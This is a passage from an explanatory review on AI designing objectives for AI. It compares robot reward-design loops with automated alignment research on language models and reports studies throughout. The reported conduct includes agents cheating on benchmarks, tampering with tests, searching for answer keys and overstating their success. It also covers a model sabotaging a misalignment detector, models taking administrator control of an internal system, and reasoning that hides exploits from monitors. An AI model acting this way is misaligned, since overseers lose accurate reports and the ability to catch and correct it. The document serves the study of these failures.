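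The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent's best solution used about 2,400 training examples made from simple templates and public datasets.

The result is impressive, but the evidence is weaker than in the main experiments, where Petri was an independent test. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison covers only these ten failures, and that they didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic's full process may also prevent problems that the audit doesn't measure.

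### Who wrote the score

| Loop | What the AI designed | Score that guided the search | Who supplied the score | Test outside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward code | F | The benchmarks' creators | None for the main results |
| April study | Methods for learning from a weak teacher | Performance gap recovered | Researchers | New tasks; a trial on Sonnet 4 |
| August study, main experiments | Training methods and data | Several public benchmarks | Researchers | Hidden benchmark; Petri; larger models |
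| August study, Opus 4.8 trial | Training data | Petri audit | Researchers chose the audit, but a model conducts and grades it | None beyond checks for side effects |

Both studies used more outside tests than Eureka did. They needed the extra tests because no instrument measures how honest a model is, whereas a robot simulator can measure exactly how far a drawer has opened. The agents did not choose the final goal or write the score in either study. The Opus 4.8 trial comes closest to automating the measure, because a model judged how well each attempt had done.

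### Is a benchmark safer than a human judge?

Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of problem is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. The original version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, went further, stating that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version drops this wording and removes "reliably" from the title. These changes make it more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each, and language models graded some of the answers.

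The argument responds to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider research that no benchmark can score. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors in judging. One such task is deciding whether a set of honesty tests shows that a new model is safe. The agents may produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if they are not trying to sabotage the work.

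Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more work than people can check carefully. Copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, which makes it dangerous to combine their results as if they were independent. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%.

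One objection is that much of this research looks like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about experimental alignment work for this reason. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science corrects its mistakes through repeated testing, while a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

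The two positions are compatible because they mostly concern different tasks. The Anthropic studies support the hopeful view where methods can be tested further. Tests on code or other benchmarks soon exposed methods that worked only where the agents had developed them. But someone still has to decide which tests matter and what the results imply about a model in use, because the scores in either study don't determine this. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train agents to judge such questions, but the method it tried at production scale has so far made no clear difference.

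People devised the performance gap score, and the agents only tried to raise it. Bowkis and colleagues also warn about the next step, in which agents write the measures themselves. If an agent's measure had a subtle flaw, all later research that used it would inherit the flaw.

### Reading the agents' records

Another group of alignment researchers studied the records of its own automated runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers' most useful tool was a check-in, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

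In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor's. Another was tuning directly against the score that was supposed to be held back, and a third made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result.

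In a second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and make it survive further training. Their first methods already got the highest possible score, so they invented harder tests of their own and used them to find a more durable method. A repeat of the run went much the same way. The researchers considered this the most successful of the three projects and suggested that the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score. This is some evidence that agents can write useful measures, though it rests on the researchers' own opinion of two runs. The agents' notes also became so hard to follow that it was difficult to check their work.

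The third task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions. A language model graded the drafts. The post barely changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher one. When the researchers asked for better science, the agents still prioritised their original instruction to maximise the score. Telling them which conclusion to argue for may have encouraged this. The researcher also dismissed a repeat of the run, but check-ins showed periods of real work in it. For example, one agent had started collecting data from an online forum after a restart cleared its memory of the contest.

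The people in charge missed cheating in a run they liked and useful work in a run they had dismissed. Someone who asks an AI to search the records for a problem they already suspect could easily make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues made their records easier to check by requiring each agent to describe and justify its method before training. A second monitor compared the description with the code, so an agent couldn't adjust its explanation to fit the result.

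An agent can lie during a check-in, and asking about its goals may prompt it to describe them more favourably than its behaviour warrants. Its submissions are harder to fake, and ten nearly identical ones in a row are evidence of score-chasing however the agent explains them.

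## Where the comparison between robots and advanced AI holds and where it fails

The robot results suggest a short argument about AI in general.

1. Designer models write rewards that train robots to do what people want.
2. Developers can run the same kind of loop on language models.
3. Therefore, designer models can write good objectives for language models.

The first statement is roughly true for tasks with a sound success measure, and Anthropic's automated researchers are an example of the second. The conclusion needs more than these two premises, because the robot loop worked under conditions that may not hold for language models:

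- The success measure is cheap to run, and the designer model doesn't control it.
- People can see what the trained policy does.
- The trainee has no picture of its grader.
- The harm from an exploit stays within the task.
- The designer model and the trainee are separate systems.

If one of these fails, the conclusion may still be true, but success with robots is no longer good evidence for it. Developers would need evidence from language models instead.

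### Goals that a program can check

In parts of mathematics, a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof, which makes it a far more reliable measure of success than any camera-based detector or other measure used in robotics. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites new results from an OpenAI system that came with independently checkable proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this usually takes far less work than checking the proof. Taylor, who runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems themselves is not growing in the same way.

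Proving a theorem is a verifiable task, meaning that a program can test for success. Other tasks are open-ended, and judging the result takes expertise and often argument. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on the two kinds of task. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

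METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a test that bears more directly on AI-written objectives. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluation is a success measure, so this is evidence that current models struggle with the second item on the list of things a designer can hand over. METR's staff presumably set a high standard, since they design evaluations themselves. The title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models may meet that standard before long.

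An agent wrote a better test for pouring wine than people had written for Eureka's kettle task, probably because pouring leaves little room for disagreement about the goal. But an AI evaluation is useful only if it measures something important that existing tests miss, and no program can confirm that it does.

Some open-ended goals can be checked, but only slowly. Testing a research plan by carrying it out might take months, but a developer could do that occasionally. Other goals, such as deciding whether a model is honest enough to release or what the next model should be good at, have no agreed test, and more time or computing power doesn't provide one.

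A developer can try to break such a goal into parts that a program can check. For honesty, the parts might include whether a model's citations exist and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. This helps, but choosing the parts is also open-ended, and a model can do well on every part while misleading people in a way none of them covers. The goals that matter most when AI designs AI are mostly like this. The robot experiments had no comparable goals, because even when their F was wrong, researchers could always say what a better F would measure.

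### Results that look right

Anyone who saw the robot pushing the package with its torso could tell that something was wrong, but finished software may give no such sign. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software tasks. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The retrieved code may be good, so someone who looked only at the code would not know that the score was measuring the ability to find answers.

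Unlike a robot stacking bricks, an AI agent can also mislead people about whether it has done its work. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the processes meant to monitor them. Rogero puts the share of severe cases at nearly 2%.

### A trainee that can reason about its grader

Eureka's policies received numbers such as joint angles and object positions. None of those numbers described F, and the policies had no concept of a test. Such a policy can still fool people. Rogero recalls an early example in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of it. Training had produced a position that looked right, which did not require the policy to have any concept of an observer.

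A language model can represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. The model may value the grader's approval in itself, or pursue it for another aim, such as avoiding modification. Either way, good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, because the model may act differently when it believes nobody is grading. The robot loop doesn't have this problem. A policy may do worse on a real robot than in simulation because the physics differ, but it doesn't behave well just because it is being tested.

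OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, looked for reward-seeking in o3, an older OpenAI model. As Rogero describes it, they trained the model to assume certain things about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then observed what it did when human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training progressed.

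A model that can reason about its test can also find exploits that small random changes to a robot's movements would almost never reach. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the answer key and tried to decode it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and 16 failures. Blocking one exploit may not be enough. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

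Asking a model for honest work does not always help either. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer probably intended. All the reported rates are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per prompt, so the rise to 95% could easily be chance. But none of the prompts brought the rate below 70%.

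### How often current models cheat

More recent rates vary widely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The rates below for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

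| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest cheating rates depend on very few incidents. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and a single cheat would produce a rate of 0.8%. There are probably more runs, since 125 can't produce a rate of 1.1%, but the order of the few models with the lowest rates could still be luck. Luck can't explain the difference between 1% and 50%, though. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate must depend heavily on how a developer trains each model.

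A low cheating rate is less reassuring in training than in use. A model that cheated in 0.8% of 100,000 training attempts would cheat 800 times, and reinforcement learning would strengthen the cheats that the verifier accepted. A rare exploit can dominate this way, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models it examined with tests of hacking skill in July 2026. It counted any action that went outside a task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that searched the records may have missed some cases.

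Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third with the opposite result. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

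### When the harm leaves the task

The robot that dragged its hip along the ground had one bad gait, produced by a policy network that only controlled running. Ma and colleagues could discard that network without affecting any other skill or robot.

A robot can damage only what is within its workspace, such as a neighbour's equipment, while an agent that operates software can do damage elsewhere with a single exploit. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

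Training on an exploit may also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. A language model uses the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for all its tasks, so rewarding it for cheating on a coding test alters the numbers that also shape how it behaves when asked to monitor another AI. Anthropic had studied in a controlled setting how specification gaming might develop into worse behaviour. Its later paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), tested this in three stages on the kind of coding tasks that the company uses to train its products.

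1. The model learns about ways to cheat on coding tests, either from its prompt or from further training on invented documents that describe them.
2. It trains on coding tasks whose tests have these weaknesses. One trick ends the program with a signal for success before the tests run. Another makes every comparison come out as equal, and a third changes the test report to "passed".
3. Researchers test the model in situations that have nothing to do with those tasks.

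Models that discovered the tricks also behaved badly in the unrelated tests. When researchers asked one of them to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. That tool was a success measure, so a model acting as designer apparently wrote a bad measure on purpose. The robot experiments don't prepare a developer for that, because GPT-4's flawed rewards were only mistakes.

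In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at AISI with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models often learned to cheat, but the effect on their other behaviour was less consistent. The table shows results for Olmo, a family of models whose developers publish every stage of training. The last column gives the results of a test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

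| Model, and where it learned the tricks | Misaligned behaviour, average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The framing test accounts for most of these averages. In the run that scored 12.8%, the other five tests averaged about 2.4%. Some of the bad behaviour had other causes. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when it trained on the same tasks with the tricks disabled, and for two of the four models, reading the documents alone raised the score before any reinforcement learning. The score of the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose little after it learned to cheat from prompts, and it fell in one combined setting.

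Learned cheating can spread to other behaviour, but how far depends on the model and the training. Golechha and colleagues had no access to Claude or Anthropic's training methods, which may explain why their results were weaker. Anthropic published another study on the subject, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, in August 2026. InternetUA reports that, as before, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

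### Mitigations and their limits

The most direct remedy is to remove the exploits before training, so that the model can't learn to use them. Developers rarely find them all, so they also need ways to limit the effect of those that remain. Anthropic tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards responses people prefer. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

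Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable, worked better. The model may still learn the exploit, but because it is following instructions, training doesn't reward it for defying what people want. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that this almost completely removed blatant misalignment, and that Anthropic says it already uses the method to train Claude. Strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely.

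Researchers don't fully understand why inoculation works, and Rogero notes that it has gaps. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it as one defence among several. Inoculation also leaves the faulty objective in place, so the model may still fail to learn the skill the task was supposed to teach. The robot loop has a simpler remedy, which is to fix the reward and train a new policy.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

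Misbehaviour can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

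Cheats still influenced agents after being rejected: 34% of agents who saw an AI reviewer turn down a cheat went on to cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems. Agents starting with an empty record cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if their earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

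The instruction that passing work would be accepted may have sounded like permission, so other instructions could produce lower rates. This objection applies less to the comparisons between groups, because Vaid varied what the agents saw. Those comparisons matter for reward-design loops in which several agents search together. ENPIRE's agents copied each other's code between robot stations, and Anthropic's automated researchers shared their findings. Deleting a bad candidate from the results, as Eureka does, is not enough if other agents have already read how it worked.

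### Designers that train their successors

GPT-4 was very different from the small robot-control networks that trained on the rewards it wrote. In language-model training, the model that writes the rewards may be an earlier version of the model being trained, or the same model, as in EvoEnv. They are then likely to share blind spots, and peculiarities can pass from one generation of models to the next.

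In a harmless case in 2026, OpenAI built a reward model to favour a "nerdy" style and give its AI more personality. The reward model also happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures, so models trained on it often mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and the new models picked up the same habit. People noticed because goblins are easy to spot. A slight tendency to approve of weak evidence could spread the same way without anyone noticing.

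In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit rewards, but didn't demonstrate any exploit, could make the model exploit rewards more or less. These preliminary results suggest that using two different models isn't enough to separate designer from trainee, because whatever the designer writes can influence a trainee that reads it.

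AI already helps build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports the estimate as a possible factor of two. Outsiders can't easily evaluate that number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Faster research leaves people less time to examine each model before it helps build another, though it doesn't mean that AI is choosing the goals.

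*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people setting the pace. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

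In the reward-design loop, waiting gives people a chance to inspect the designer model before it writes more objectives. A fault is much easier to deal with at that point than after it has shaped the data, tests and rewards used to build another model.

Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on how hard the faults are to find. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later had administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. A 60-day wait could have ended before then, though evaluators looking for faults might have found the problem sooner. If nobody knows how to test whether a model writes honest evaluations, three months may also be too short to develop a test.

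The proposal assumes, as Amodei does, that careful work can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The robot evidence can't settle the disagreement, because it shows that careful work helps when there is a reliable F, and the dispute is about what happens without one.

### What is easier with language models

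People can't interpret a robot policy's internal numbers by reading them. Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning and leave a log of every action, which gives inspectors far more evidence than a video does. AISI used a language model to search these records and measured its performance against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts that researchers had collected for other purposes and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. Roboticists could review old videos in a similar way, but the videos would not include written reasoning that could reveal a plan to cheat.

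The records don't always reveal reward hacking. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on finding one would miss more than a quarter. Questioning the model is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in less than half of cases, the models AISI tested said they had done wrong when asked afterwards.

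Using records of a model's reasoning in training can make them less reliable. A model penalised for mentioning an exploit in its reasoning can learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues saw something similar without such a penalty. When they added a common term to the training objective that keeps a model close to its starting point, some models still learned to cheat but wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly. Developers therefore have to choose between using the records as evidence and using them as a reward.

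Planted exploits avoid part of this difficulty. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, built loopholes into command-line tasks so that a program can detect and count when agents use them, without a human inspector or an AI judge. Efroni also used the tasks to test whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits that the warning doesn't describe. This comes close to the catch-rate experiment that robot research still lacks. The benchmark covers only loopholes that somebody thought to plant, but researchers could also use its tasks to measure how many cheats a monitor finds in the transcripts.

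Developers can also attack and repair their tests automatically, as Zeng and colleagues did, at a small fraction of what the tasks cost. The spread in Gray Swan's results is somewhat encouraging, because capable models from some companies cheated in about 1% of runs, which suggests that training a capable model doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. However, a model could also get that score because it recognised the test.

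### Where robots are the harder case

For routine work, mistakes are often harder to undo when training a robot than when training AI in software. A developer can copy a software environment a thousand times and restore it after a bad attempt, but has to replace a robot's broken gearbox. ENPIRE's agents had to set limits on the arms' movement before they could start experimenting, and DrEureka's robot walked on a ball while a person held its leash.

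Real trials are also slow. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 attempts with no failures. At two minutes per attempt, one robot needs ten hours, whereas software can run all 300 at once. For a failure rate below 0.1%, the robot needs about 3,000 attempts, or 100 hours, and wear on its motors may change the results during testing. A search on Eureka's scale is not feasible on hardware, so robot designers depend on simulators.

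Success can also be harder to recognise, as shown by the judge that gave full marks for a shut drawer. But the real world gives roboticists a check that no designer model wrote. The gait that F favoured in simulation failed as soon as it was tried in the real world, in front of the people who had trained it. A coding agent's exploit doesn't face a similar change in physics when the agent is released. If a user's tests have the same weaknesses as the training tests, the exploit will keep working.
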